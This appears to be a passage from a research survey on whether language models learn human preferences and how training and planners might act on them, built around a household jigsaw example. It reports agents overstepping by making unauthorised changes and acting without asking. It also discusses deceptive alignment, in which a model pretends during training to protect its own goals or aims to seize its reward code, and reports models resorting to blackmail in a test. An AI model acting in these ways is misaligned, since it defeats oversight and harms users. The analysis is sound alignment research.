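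There is some reason to expect language models to learn to predict people's choices after they learn the skills this requires. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple tasks in four families of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. They mostly learned tasks that combine several skills after the skills themselves. If predicting a choice requires recognising both what is good for someone and what they believe, models should learn to do it after learning both. But the study did not test preferences, and a model could learn to predict many common choices directly from text, without combining these skills.

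Reward models might show more directly when a language model learns human preferences. One could train a reward model from each of a series of pretraining checkpoints, using the same preference data every time, and see when accuracy stops improving. Christian and colleagues saved checkpoints only from reward-model training, so their checkpoints show how preference data changes a model but not when it acquired its leanings during pretraining.

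Another gap in the evidence is when models learn to represent conflicts between values. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to ease a dying patient's pain, but only in finished models. The directions for the two concerns in conflict accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's own direction, compared with about 4% for two unrelated concerns. So the models represent a dilemma as more than the sum of its two sides, but the result doesn't show when they learned to do this or which side they would favour.

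Language models may not start to model individual tastes at any point in training. Even after training, the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built barely captured how one person's answers differ from another's. A network might learn within its first few billion tokens that people dislike having their things broken, but finish training without learning much about whether a particular owner minds if someone moves her jigsaw.

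## Whether later training makes a model act on what it knows

A model that can predict how people feel when their things are broken won't necessarily avoid breaking them. Pretraining rewards it for predicting a vandal's boasts as much as a careful assistant's apologies, so post-training has to make careful behavior the default. Some researchers hope it will do this by getting the model to choose its actions using the concept it already has of what people want.

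### Using the model of people as a shortcut

The second half of Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* describes how later training might lead a model to act on what it knows about human wants without anyone arranging it. Any feedback about what people want is only a rough measure of it. Annotators get tired, misread plans and overlook details, so a system that predicted their labels perfectly would have learned how annotators behave rather than what people want. Wentworth suggests that poor data could help. If the labels are noisy enough, a system may predict them about as well from what people want as from a detailed model of the annotators. A system with access to a pretrained network could then score well by using the network's existing representation of what people want. It might never learn to model the annotators instead, even though doing so would score slightly better.

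Suppose training settles on the rule with the lowest total in bits. That total includes the bits needed to add the rule to the network, plus an average error for every comparison in the data.

| Rule for picking the better plan | Bits to add the rule | Error per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The table looks bare | 5 | 0.80 |
| The owner wants it | 10 | 0.70 |
| The annotators would pick it | 200 | 0.65 |

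The rule about bare tables needs the fewest bits overall when there are fewer than 50 comparisons, the rule about the owner when there are between 50 and 3,800, and the rule about the annotators when there are more. Wentworth calls the middle range a window and warns that it may not exist. People write a lot about filling in forms carelessly, so a pretrained network may already have learned how annotators behave. If that reduced the bits needed to state the annotator rule to 15, the window would end at 100 comparisons. At 12 bits there would be no window.

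Wentworth expects most training objectives to fail, because even a little data can distinguish them from what people want. He hopes developers will try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well. But this favours systems that look good to the people checking them. He expects this kind of deception, which requires no intent, to be the main way the approach fails.

He gives the approach a 10–20% chance of working if the network has a simple embedding of human values. He puts the probability of that condition at 70%, which implies a 7–14% chance overall, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%. If the approach worked, the system would aim at a basically correct model of human values, so it could help design its successors without small errors growing with each generation. However, nobody would have a sure way to tell that it had worked.

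### Understanding the goal before having one

David Wheaton offered a much more confident argument in 2023. He wanted to know how likely deceptive alignment is. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later, when people no longer correct it. Wheaton thinks this requires four properties:

- Goal-directed behaviour: the model pursues some goal in the outside world.
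- Long-term goals: it cares about results beyond the current training episode.
- Understanding of the training goal: it knows what its developers are trying to make it do.
- Situational awareness: it knows that it is a model in training, and that its behaviour now will affect how its weights change.

Wheaton considers it safe if a model understands the training goal before it pursues goals of its own, and well before it pursues long-term ones. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps, then doesn't need to build a separate goal, because it can raise the reward at once by connecting the model's choices to a concept the model already has. Wheaton also sees little danger if a model starts with a crude short-term goal, then comes to understand the training goal, and only later acquires long-term goals. Until then it has no reason to pretend, so its mistakes are visible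 and training can correct them. The dangerous case is a model that has long-term goals before it understands the training goal, or acquires both at about the same time.

The model's understanding of what people want can be rough, because training can correct it. For example, an assistant might aim to do what its owner wants but not realise that her half-finished jigsaw matters to her. If it breaks up the jigsaw, it loses reward, and the correction improves its concept of what she wants, which is also its goal. It can't pretend to share the developers' goal, because it doesn't know of any difference between their goal and its own. An assistant that wants a bare table, and knows that the owner wants her jigsaw safe, could pretend straight away.

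Wheaton expected pretraining to produce the safe order. Pretraining teaches a model about following instructions and about ethics, but it scores each predicted token separately, so it doesn't reward giving up accuracy now for a benefit later. He also thought that a network would not get better at predicting web text by knowing it was a model in training. He put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1% for powerful AI trained roughly as language models are.

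### How a model might learn to pretend

Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks a model can do well in training by having exactly the right goal built in, by aiming at whatever it understands the training goal to be, or by having another long-term goal and pretending to share the training goal. Wheaton is counting on the second. Hubinger agrees that this is more likely than a perfect built-in goal, but he considers pretending even more likely.

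His main argument is that a network starting from random weights soon acquires a rough goal, and each further improvement to that goal helps less than the one before. In the kitchen example, learning not to throw things away prevents most disasters, while learning to hide the bill from guests matters only occasionally. Knowledge of the world, including the fact that the model is in training, stays useful for longer, so the model will probably understand its training before its goal is quite right. If it has any long-term goal by then, it can work out that behaving well will protect that goal from further changes. Its performance then jumps, whereas perfecting the goal would have taken many steps with little gain from each.

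A model might also miss the training goal slightly, by aiming at the code that computes its reward instead of what that code is supposed to measure. It would do well in training, but afterwards it would have a reason to seize the computer that runs the code.

Hubinger's second argument doesn't depend on the order of events. Gradient descent seems biased towards simple solutions, which tend to be those that many different settings of the weights can produce. A model that pretends can have almost any long-term goal, so many settings produce such a model. Pretending takes extra reasoning, so pressure to compute quickly would favour honest models, but Hubinger doubts that developers would accept the loss of performance.

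The checkpoint studies support Wheaton on one point. Base models learn moral meaning within about the first 1% of pretraining, long before anyone trains them to pursue a goal, so Hubinger's picture of an ignorant network acquiring a goal fits them poorly. But they may learn only a general sense of good and bad that early, and refining it could be as slow as Hubinger says.

Wheaton also addresses the sudden jump in performance. Gradient descent makes small changes that help immediately, and making a short-sighted model care very slightly more about the future wouldn't make pretending worthwhile, so the jump would have to start from a model that already had long-term goals for some other reason. Wheaton expects developers to train for such goals deliberately, but only after training on shorter tasks.

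His argument seems weaker about what the training goal is. It assumes that training includes cases in which a model with the wrong goal would behave worse. He points out that a model that pretends must have met such cases, because otherwise it would have had no reason to pretend. A model with a rival goal that fits every training example would not need to pretend, and he finds it hard to imagine such a goal for a model trained on varied instructions. But the table above contains a candidate, "do what the annotators would approve of", which fits the annotators' labels at least as well as "do what the owner wants".

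A commenter raised the same problem with Wheaton's argument. Annotators have biases and dogmas, so they will sometimes reward a model for lying, and a model that understood this from pretraining might just aim for high ratings. Wheaton accepts that models which seek reward directly could be dangerous, but he treats them as a separate problem that his 1% figure doesn't cover.

### What else human text teaches

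Another objection is that pretraining teaches much more than the training goal. People have long-term aims, know what situation they are in, and often act more loyal to an employer than they feel. A network has to model all of this to predict their writing. One commenter illustrated the danger with an actor who plays a harmless, helpful assistant for a while. If asked what the assistant is thinking but not saying, the actor may well describe some hidden resentment or ambition. The commenter guessed that in at least 80% of training runs, something like deceptive alignment would become a plausible account of the assistant's motives at some early point in reinforcement learning. The outcome would then depend on whether further training strengthens or weakens it.

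A 2026 essay that shares Wentworth's title, *Alignment By Default*, argues that pretraining fills a model with human norms and that post-training works by selecting among them. It is hopeful about alignment, though it accepts that models inherit the bad along with the good. As an example of the bad, it cites Anthropic's research on patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to emotionally charged situations and come largely from pretraining. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model resort to blackmail more often in a test. The essay sees such failures as the familiar faults of people under pressure, and suggests ordinary remedies such as clearer instructions and better supervision.

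The essay concedes that a system can model norms without following them, just as an actor can play a saint convincingly without being one. It argues that a model that has learned the whole range of human conduct at least gives post-training something to select from. That seems right, but the range includes conduct we don't want, so the result depends on what post-training selects.

### Which features reinforcement learning uses

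Wentworth and Wheaton both assume that later training will more readily use a concept that the pretrained network already represents simply. Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023).

The model continued film reviews, and a feature of the prompt determined whether the continuation should be positive or negative. In one task, every prompt started with a rating out of ten, and the model had to write positively if the rating was above 6. In the simplest version of the training data, the word "review" appeared in every prompt with a rating above 6 and in no others, so the model could earn its reward by reading the rating or just by detecting the word.

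Cruz and colleagues also measured how easily a probe could detect each feature in the network before reinforcement learning. They then tested the trained models on prompts where the two features did not coincide. The easier the right feature had been to detect compared with the misleading one, the more reward the models earned on these prompts.

Developers can correct a model that relies on the wrong feature by adding training examples that contain the wrong feature without the right one. The models needed no such examples when the right feature was easiest to detect. In three harder tasks, these examples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data.

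This remedy can backfire. When 50% of the examples are corrective, only a quarter of the prompts contain the right feature, so a model that always writes negative text is correct three-quarters of the time. In this task, models trained with a high share of corrective examples did much worse on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues think these models had probably learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

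This helps Wentworth and Wheaton's case if a network can detect "what the owner wants" more easily than the alternatives, but it may not be able to. In Reblitz-Richardson's checkpoints, probes could separate positive from negative words earlier and more accurately than they could detect moral meaning that depends on context. If the polite-sounding plan is nearly always the right one in training, a model may learn to prefer politeness. To prevent that, developers would need many examples in which a polite-sounding plan ruins the jigsaw.

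The experiments were small. The largest model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, and each task had only one misleading feature. The researchers also excluded training runs in which the model failed to learn the basic task. A cue for writing cheerful text is also very different from a goal.

More recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning relies heavily on what is already in a network. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares reasoning models trained on tasks with checkable answers to an approximation that starts from the base model and treats the effects of changing its weights as linear. The approximation very closely matched the models trained by reinforcement learning, but it failed for models trained by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also left more of the weights unchanged.

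Staying close to the base model also limits how much a model can learn from hard problems. So if pretraining gives a network only a crude concept of what people want, reinforcement learning may be a poor way to improve that concept.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

One way to test the objection about human text is to change the text about AI systems that a network is trained on and see whether its behavior changes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. They trained the first on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For the second, they replaced documents about AI, or about menacing machines such as HAL 9000, with other text. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly (for one version) or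 well (for the other) when the stakes are high.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The questions came from two sets of sources, and the researchers wrote synthetic documents to match only one set. The table shows how often each base model picked the harmful action when the prompt cast it as an AI assistant.

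| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, minus text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row shows the most impressive result. The model did slightly better on the questions in the second column, for which it had read no related documents, than on those in the first, for which it had read an average of about 2,800 per question. This suggests that it hadn't just memorised the answers.

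Models that guessed between the two options would choose the harmful one about 50% of the time, close to the observed 45% and 51%. These averages could hide strong leanings on particular questions, but they don't show that the models generally preferred harmful actions.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model that had read only ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also chose harmful actions less often than the one that had read only ordinary text. This may be because it had learned to represent bad conduct clearly, which made that conduct easier for post-training to target. That explanation would fit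 the findings of Cruz and colleagues.

Documents about well-behaved AI can still help when they are added late in training. In a comparison of post-trained models, the rate of harmful choices was 13.2% when the documents were added throughout training and 15.2% when about a tenth as many were added during only the last 1% of base-model training.

All four models were trained on much the same writing about people, so they presumably learned about the same amount about what people want, though Tice and colleagues didn't test this. The models differed in what they had learned about how an AI assistant behaves. A model can apparently learn a good deal about people and still need other information, or other training, to determine how it acts as an assistant.

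The experiment also weakens one of Wheaton's assumptions. Its filter for text about AI flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, so knowing about AI systems helps a network predict the web, although the network could know a lot about them without knowing that it is an AI system itself.

These models were much less capable than the best ones, and each came from a single training run. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well in a long task. The post-training included no reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse and toxic text, while the test was about deception and seeking power. Better-targeted post-training might have closed more of the gap.

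### How the order of post-training stages matters

People want different things, so a model that knows about all of their preferences still has to act on somebody's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied how post-training affects whose preferences a model acts on. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and built 11 sets of training data in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used three base models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights.

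Every model began with supervised fine-tuning. Some then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. Some instead went through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers and learns from the differences between their rewards. Others had both, in either order.

On questions the training data covered, all of these routes amplified the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the training answers came from Democrats, for instance, then among the model's answers that matched either group, more than 70% matched the Democrats. The amplification was smallest for routes that ended with GRPO, and it shrank when the models reasoned before answering. The models also leaned towards the larger group on questions the training data hadn't covered, though less strongly.

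Liu and colleagues then tried to undo a preference. They made 11 versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and trained each one further. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version back to balance when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. With DPO, balanced data had little effect, and versions with an extreme lean needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. With GRPO, no mixture of answers could restore some versions to balance.

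GRPO's failure makes sense because it learns from differences in reward between a model's attempts. If the model gives the same answer every time, all its attempts get the same reward, and it has nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar reason why GRPO exaggerates less when it comes after DPO, which makes models very sure of their answers.

A preference that a model learned early and kept was also hard to change by other means. Among models trained in two stages, an intervention meant to override the preference had a flip rate of 58% in those that were neutral after both stages and 2% in those that leaned Republican after both.

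This kind of persistence could support either Wheaton's or Hubinger's argument, because a model may keep an aim it acquires early, whether that aim is right or wrong. The parallel is loose, since a lean in survey answers is much simpler than a goal. The results are more directly relevant to the kitchen example. A base model may be able to predict what both the owner and her sister would want done about the bill. Which of them a post-trained assistant follows could depend on the mixture of examples and the order of the training stages, which are unrelated to whose bill it is.

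### What the model itself values

One of Wheaton's critics distinguished the part of a system that predicts what people want from the part that approves plans. Researchers have begun to look inside models for something like the second part.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, studied the language model Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and a user replies with +1 or −1. From each conversation, they took a paragraph the assistant wrote after working out the rule, and subtracted the model's average activations before the dash from its average activations after it. Averaging these differences over the conversations gave a direction in activation space that distinguishes success from what came before it.

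Outside the game, activations lay further along the direction when the model was confident about its answer to a mathematics problem, and moved back along it when the model was about to change its approach. Pushing the activations further along the direction made the model reconsider its work less often and put fewer comments in its code.

The direction measures the model's estimate of whether it is on track to reach its current goal, not what the model thinks a person wants. The two could be correlated when the goal is to please someone.

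Preference training can change what raises the estimate. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The preferred word scored highest along the direction 21% of the time before this training, which is about chance, and 36.2% of the time afterwards. Copies that had to use their preferred word when naming variables also wrote shorter code with fewer comments, so the word may have raised their confidence in an unrelated task.

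Training attached the model's internal signal for being on track to "grapefruit", an arbitrary word that nobody wants in a program, without using anything the model had learned about people. Training could presumably attach the same signal to a careful plan for the jigsaw, but success would not show that the model had used its prediction of how the owner would feel.

### Saying that an action is harmful and taking it anyway

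Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute report, found that a model often took an action in a test even though it answered correctly, when asked directly, that the action would harm real people. Laubrock's experiments had shown that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. This report shows that a model can also give the right answer and not act on it, so its answers about harm can be poor evidence of how it will act.

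Good behavior after training is also weak evidence that a model is using what it knows. The arguments by Wentworth and Wheaton require an assistant's choices to depend on its own prediction of what people want, and none of these experiments tested that directly. An assistant could learn from thousands of examples to leave jigsaws alone without ever using its prediction of what the owner wants. It would then leave a jigsaw alone even if the owner had asked it to throw the jigsaw away.

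## How a planner could use a model's knowledge of preferences

An assistant that predicts what the owner wants could use that prediction to choose between plans. Decision theory has a standard rule for this. For each plan a, the planner lists the outcomes s that might follow, multiplies the probability of each outcome by a score for how good it is, and adds up the results. It then picks the plan with the highest total:

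choose the a that maximises Σ P(s|a) × U(s)

P(s|a) is the probability of outcome s if the planner carries out plan a. U(s) is the score, which decision theorists call utility.

Pretraining might supply some of P, since people write a lot about what happens to things they carry on trays, but very little about how firmly a particular robot grips. If a network has an internal preference model, that model would supply U. Otherwise, someone has to write U by hand, for example as a measure of how bare the table looks in a photograph.

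### Three plans for the jigsaw

Suppose the planner is considering three plans. It can tip everything on the table into a box, carry the jigsaw away on a tray and then clear the rest, or clear the table around the jigsaw. It doesn't know whether the owner minds having the jigsaw moved, even carefully. The table below gives invented probabilities and scores out of 10.

| Plan | What may happen | Probability | Score for a bare table | Score if she doesn't mind a careful move | Score if she minds any move |
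|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | The jigsaw breaks up | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Box | It stays in one piece | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Tray | It stays in one piece | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Tray | It slips and scatters over the table | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it | The guests have enough room | 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it | The guests are cramped | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The rule gives these totals:

| Plan | Bare table | She doesn't mind | She minds | 30% chance that she minds |
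|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | **10** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Tray | 9.5 | **9** | 1.8 | **6.84** |
| Leave it | 3 | 6 | **6** | 6 |

The planner whose only goal is a bare table chooses the box. A planner that uses the owner's preferences chooses the tray if she doesn't mind and leaves the jigsaw alone if she does. If it is unsure, it averages the two columns, weighted by probability, and chooses the tray as long as the chance that she minds is below about 42%.

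The best choice also depends on the probabilities. If the jigsaw survived the tray only half the time, the tray's total for an owner who doesn't mind would fall from 9 to 5, and leaving the jigsaw where it is would be better.

The rule also needs the scores to be in the right proportions. Suppose the owner doesn't mind a careful move, but the two outcomes of leaving the jigsaw score 9.8 and 9 instead of 8 and 4. All the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the jigsaw now totals 9.4 and beats moving it on the tray, which carries a 10% risk of disaster. A preference model could therefore rank every pair of outcomes correctly and still lead the planner to the wrong plan. Most tests in earlier sections check only such rankings. One could estimate the proportions by having a model predict which gambles the owner would accept, but Hu and colleagues found that models predict choices between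 gambles less well than they predict opinions.

### When it pays to ask first

Suppose the chance that she minds is 30%. If the planner has to choose now, its best option is the tray, which scores 6.84 on average. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it will use the tray 70% of the time and leave the jigsaw 30% of the time, for an average of 8.1. Asking therefore raises the average by 1.26 points. If interrupting her while she gets dressed lowers the score by 0.5, the planner should ask.

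With these numbers, it should ask whenever the chance that she minds is between about 12% and 83%. Outside that range, her answer is too unlikely to change the plan for asking to be worthwhile.

A planner that relies on an overconfident model will ask too few questions. If the model puts the chance at 5% when it is 30%, the question will seem worth only 0.21 points, so the planner will choose the tray without asking and average 6.84 points instead of 7.6. This is a realistic worry, because Canavan and colleagues found that unsupervised methods were about as confident about contested political claims as about mathematics. Her answer is also only a stated preference, which may be enough for the jigsaw but not for the bill.

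Current agents often act before they have found out enough. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put six models in charge of a robot, cameras and appliances in a simulated house. When a smoke alarm goes off, the cause may be an overheating pan, a pan on fire, someone cooking or a faulty sensor. Every action has a drawback, and even looking first takes time, which matters because an overheating pan catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm. The best model scored 61.9%. The models failed by doing something they shouldn't have more than twice as often as they failed by not doing something necessary. Three of them switched off the stove or the water main before looking at a single image, even when nothing was wrong.

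*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found similar behaviour in office work. It tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted any change the user hadn't authorised as a side effect. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, but 12.8% of those successful runs also had a side effect. On unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. When a request was ambiguous, for instance because two emails from the same sender had the same subject, the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, although they had been instructed to ask. *HINTBench* (2026) describes other kinds of overreach, such as booking a hotel for a user who only wanted a comparison of three hotels.

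In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling three models to confirm before acting reduced side effects by 52% to 71%, but it also reduced the share of goals reached by 13 to 17 percentage points. If side effects had been as common in this experiment as in the main one, where they occurred in 15.2% of runs, confirming would have prevented about 8 to 11 per 100 runs. On that assumption, confirming was worthwhile only if a side effect was at least roughly one to two times as bad as an unfinished task. That comparison depends on U, and the answer is surely different for a stray calendar invitation and a deleted file.

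An agent that can't ask the user questions can sometimes still inspect its environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave 16 models 205 requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone without asking the user anything. In one request, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. A good agent checks the sound settings, discovers that the two earbuds would play different channels at different volumes, and fixes this.

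The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. One common failure was acting without checking settings or calendars that would have revealed what the user needed. The scenarios were harder than everyday requests, because the researchers kept only those that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed. Newer models may do better, but in this test GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5% of the scenarios, while its predecessor GPT-5 passed 44.9%.

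### Asking a language model to judge outcomes

The simplest way to get U from a language model is to describe an outcome and ask how good it is, as Barnett proposed. This assumes that the description includes everything that matters and that the model's answer reflects what it has learned. If the description includes the clear table and the box in the hall but omits the state of the jigsaw, the score will be too high.

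Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3 in *Reward Design with Language Models*. They told GPT-3 what a user wanted, using either a few examples or a short description, then described what a learning agent had done and asked whether the agent's behaviour fitted the user's aim. The agent got a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The table shows how often the trained agents behaved as the user wanted. The baseline was a small model trained on the same examples or, for the two-player games, GPT-3 prompted without the user's aim.

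| Task | Baseline | GPT-3 as judge | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or refusing a split of money | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player games with one move each | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiating over books, hats and balls | 33% | 80% | 84% |

These results are good for such an early model, but a planner can't tell from a yes-or-no answer how much better one outcome is than another.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a post-trained Llama 2 model to get more finely graded scores for NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. Llama compared pairs of messages that the game displays, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices, then trained an agent on that reward. The agent achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. The researchers could also change the agent's style with a sentence in Llama's prompt. When they told Llama to prefer agents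 that fight, for instance, the trained agent killed 150% more monsters.

The wording of the prompt could also have unwanted effects. In one task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, and the researchers combined Llama's reward with a reward for finding it. With the original prompt, the agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster so that another creature would look like the oracle, but with a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same, it learned to find the real oracle. The behavior of a planner that gets its U this way may depend on details of wording that seemed unimportant.

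A judge can also consider how an agent reached an outcome. *LCO* (2026) prompts a language model to read everything an agent did and decide whether its methods went against people's unstated expectations, even if those methods failed. Such a judge would mark down an assistant that tried to tip the jigsaw into a box and stopped only because the owner's sister walked in, while a judge that saw only the final state of the table would miss the attempt.

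### Reading scores from activations

A planner could also get its scores from a read-out attached to the network's activations instead of from the model's answers to questions. Gao called this reward model extraction and suggested several ways to find the right part of the network. One was Wentworth's idea of training on a rough measure of what people want and hoping that the network connects that measure to a concept it already has. Another was to locate the concept with interpretability tools, which show how a network works inside. A third was to adjust a prompt made of numbers instead of words until it selects the right part of the network.

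The method is attractive because the target could be any consistent idea that people can express in language, even idealised preferences, which nobody can observe in people's choices. But the method depends on pretraining forming a usable representation of the target and on someone being able to recognise it. Gao gave it about a 10% chance of working. He thought developers might need special training data to make the representation good enough, and he didn't expect the extracted reward to withstand strong optimisation. He would therefore have used it as one part of a larger reward, in a system whose main job was to help find a better solution to alignment.

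The read-outs in earlier sections fall far short of this. The direction that Freire and colleagues found measures only something like pleasantness, and a probe trained to separate good outcomes from bad ones might not score them in the right proportions.

### Using probabilities as a guide to people's plans

A language model also assigns a probability to every plan someone might write down. If people chose their plans by the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of a plan's probability would be β times its expected utility, plus a constant. The planner could then get the whole sum in its rule from the model, without separating P from U.

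This approach, like Li and colleagues' hidden reward, treats what is common as good. If more people in the training text sweep everything into a box than use a tray, the box scores higher, even if most of the people who used it regret it.

It seems more sensible to let the language model propose plans and get the scores elsewhere. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues) does this for text. A large, unchanged model proposes continuations, and a search favours those to which a small tuned model assigns a much higher probability than its untuned version does. That gap is an implicit reward of the kind described earlier. A household planner built this way would mostly consider plans that a person might make, so it would avoid many bizarre ideas but also miss good plans that people rarely write about.

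### Pointing the planner's own search at the concept

The methods so far give a planner scores from a language model. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth instead proposes changing the goal of an AI system's own internal search, which he calls retargeting the search. He assumes that the trained system has a concept of something suitable, such as what its user intends, and a general search process that can pursue any goal it is given. With good enough interpretability tools, someone could find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept.

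If it worked, developers would no longer have to hope that training had given the system the goal they intended, though they would still have to choose that goal. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" is easier to express in a network's own terms than "human values". He would repeat the rewiring throughout training, so that the system never becomes capable while it has the wrong goal. He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that a network's concepts of the things we care about may exist but be very fuzzy.

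In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one reader doubted that capable systems will rely on a search that anyone can retarget. No computer can compare 10^100 plans. A system might compare ten or a million, and most of its skill would lie in coming up with them. An assistant that had learned to make tables bare might never think of the tray, and giving it a better goal wouldn't change that. Another reader pointed out that the chess program Stockfish's shortcuts for judging whether a move will help to win would be no use to someone who wanted as many pawns as possible.

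Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and work for any goal. In a maze, for example, you can estimate how far away a place is by ignoring the walls, which helps you find a route between any two points. He also said that a search often breaks a problem into smaller ones, and that only the outermost search needs a new goal. The assistant's outermost search would aim at what the owner wants, while smaller searches would look for a tray or a free shelf. The first reader found this design plausible but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

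Anyone can already retarget a language-model agent more crudely by changing its prompt. This changes the agent's task, but as the previous section showed, an agent may still take actions it can identify as harmful.

### Planning for one person and for many

Suppose 30% of a million owners mind having a jigsaw moved. A planner that has to treat them all alike will choose the tray, just as it would for one owner with a 30% chance of minding, and 300,000 owners will each get a total of 1.8. The planner could settle the matter for a single owner by asking, but asking a million would only confirm that they disagree, unless it can treat them differently. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same to every owner.

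In the study by Kwon and colleagues, ten people each chose how an agent should negotiate for them. Four wanted a roughly polite or compromising style and four a roughly stubborn or competitive one, so an agent trained on the average of everyone's preferences would have suited few of them. Each person supplied three examples with short explanations. On average, they rated the agent trained on their own examples 3.7 out of 5 for fitting their chosen style, compared with 1.6 for an agent trained on the same examples with the labels reversed.

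*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) measured how much general knowledge helps a model predict one person's preferences. Each of its 96 test scenes listed some objects, the places they could go, and a few examples of where one user puts things. Using common sense alone, a version of GPT-3 put 45.6% of new objects where the user wanted them. Random guessing would have got about 30%, since there were 3.5 places on average. With the examples, the model got 78.5%. When it first summarised the examples as a rule, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, it got 91.2%.

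A real robot using this method put away 85% of objects correctly. Its mistakes came from failing to find, recognise or handle objects. The language model chose the right place for every object the robot located. So a model that knows little about an individual can still be very good at working out a preference from a few examples, at least when the person follows a simple rule.

The user doesn't always have to provide examples. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that watches which tasks a person does alone and which they ask it to do, and learns which kinds of effort they want to avoid, such as lifting or walking. When a request is vague, a model that handles both images and text suggests possible tasks. The robot scores each task by multiplying its relevance to the situation by the estimated chance that this person would want help with it, then offers the highest-scoring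 tasks and lets the person choose.

In the kitchen example, clearing the plates might score 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and moving the jigsaw 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This formula is simpler than the planner's rule because it ignores how bad a mistake would be. This omission does less harm here than it would in a robot that acted without offering a choice.

### Long plans

If a planner uses U to score every step of a long plan, the errors in U add up. Suppose the preference model overrates each polite-sounding step by 0.2 points. A plan with ten such steps gains 2 points, enough to beat a plan that is really 1 point better. Independent errors of the same typical size would partly cancel, typically leaving a total error of about 0.6 points over ten steps, so consistent biases are the greater danger. The planner could score only the final outcome, but then it would have to predict further ahead and would ignore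 any harm done along the way.

Kwon and colleagues' results show that an agent can do poorly on a long task even with a good U. Agents trained with GPT-3 as the judge did worse in negotiations, which could last 100 steps, than in the one-step games. But agents trained on the true reward also scored only 84% in the negotiations, so most of the shortfall came from the difficulty of learning to negotiate.

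An even more basic problem is that household robots still often fail at the physical steps of a task, and a perfect model of the owner's wishes can't fix that. *PAIR* (2026) collected realistic requests from survey participants, which took 9.9 subtasks on average. Six versions of robot-control models completed none of the 120 episodes they attempted. They succeeded at only 1.2% of the subtasks that involved placing an object, usually because they had already failed to pick it up or to open a door. Even a robot that got each step right 95% of the time would complete only about 60% of ten-step tasks.

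A planner can also lose track of preferences during a long task. When a conversation gets too long, some systems replace the earlier part with a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests whether these systems still obey users' side constraints afterwards, such as an instruction to show a drafted email before sending it. If the owner says early in the evening that nobody should touch the jigsaw, and the summary leaves this out, the assistant will make all its later plans with the wrong U.

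## What happens when a planner searches hard against learned preferences

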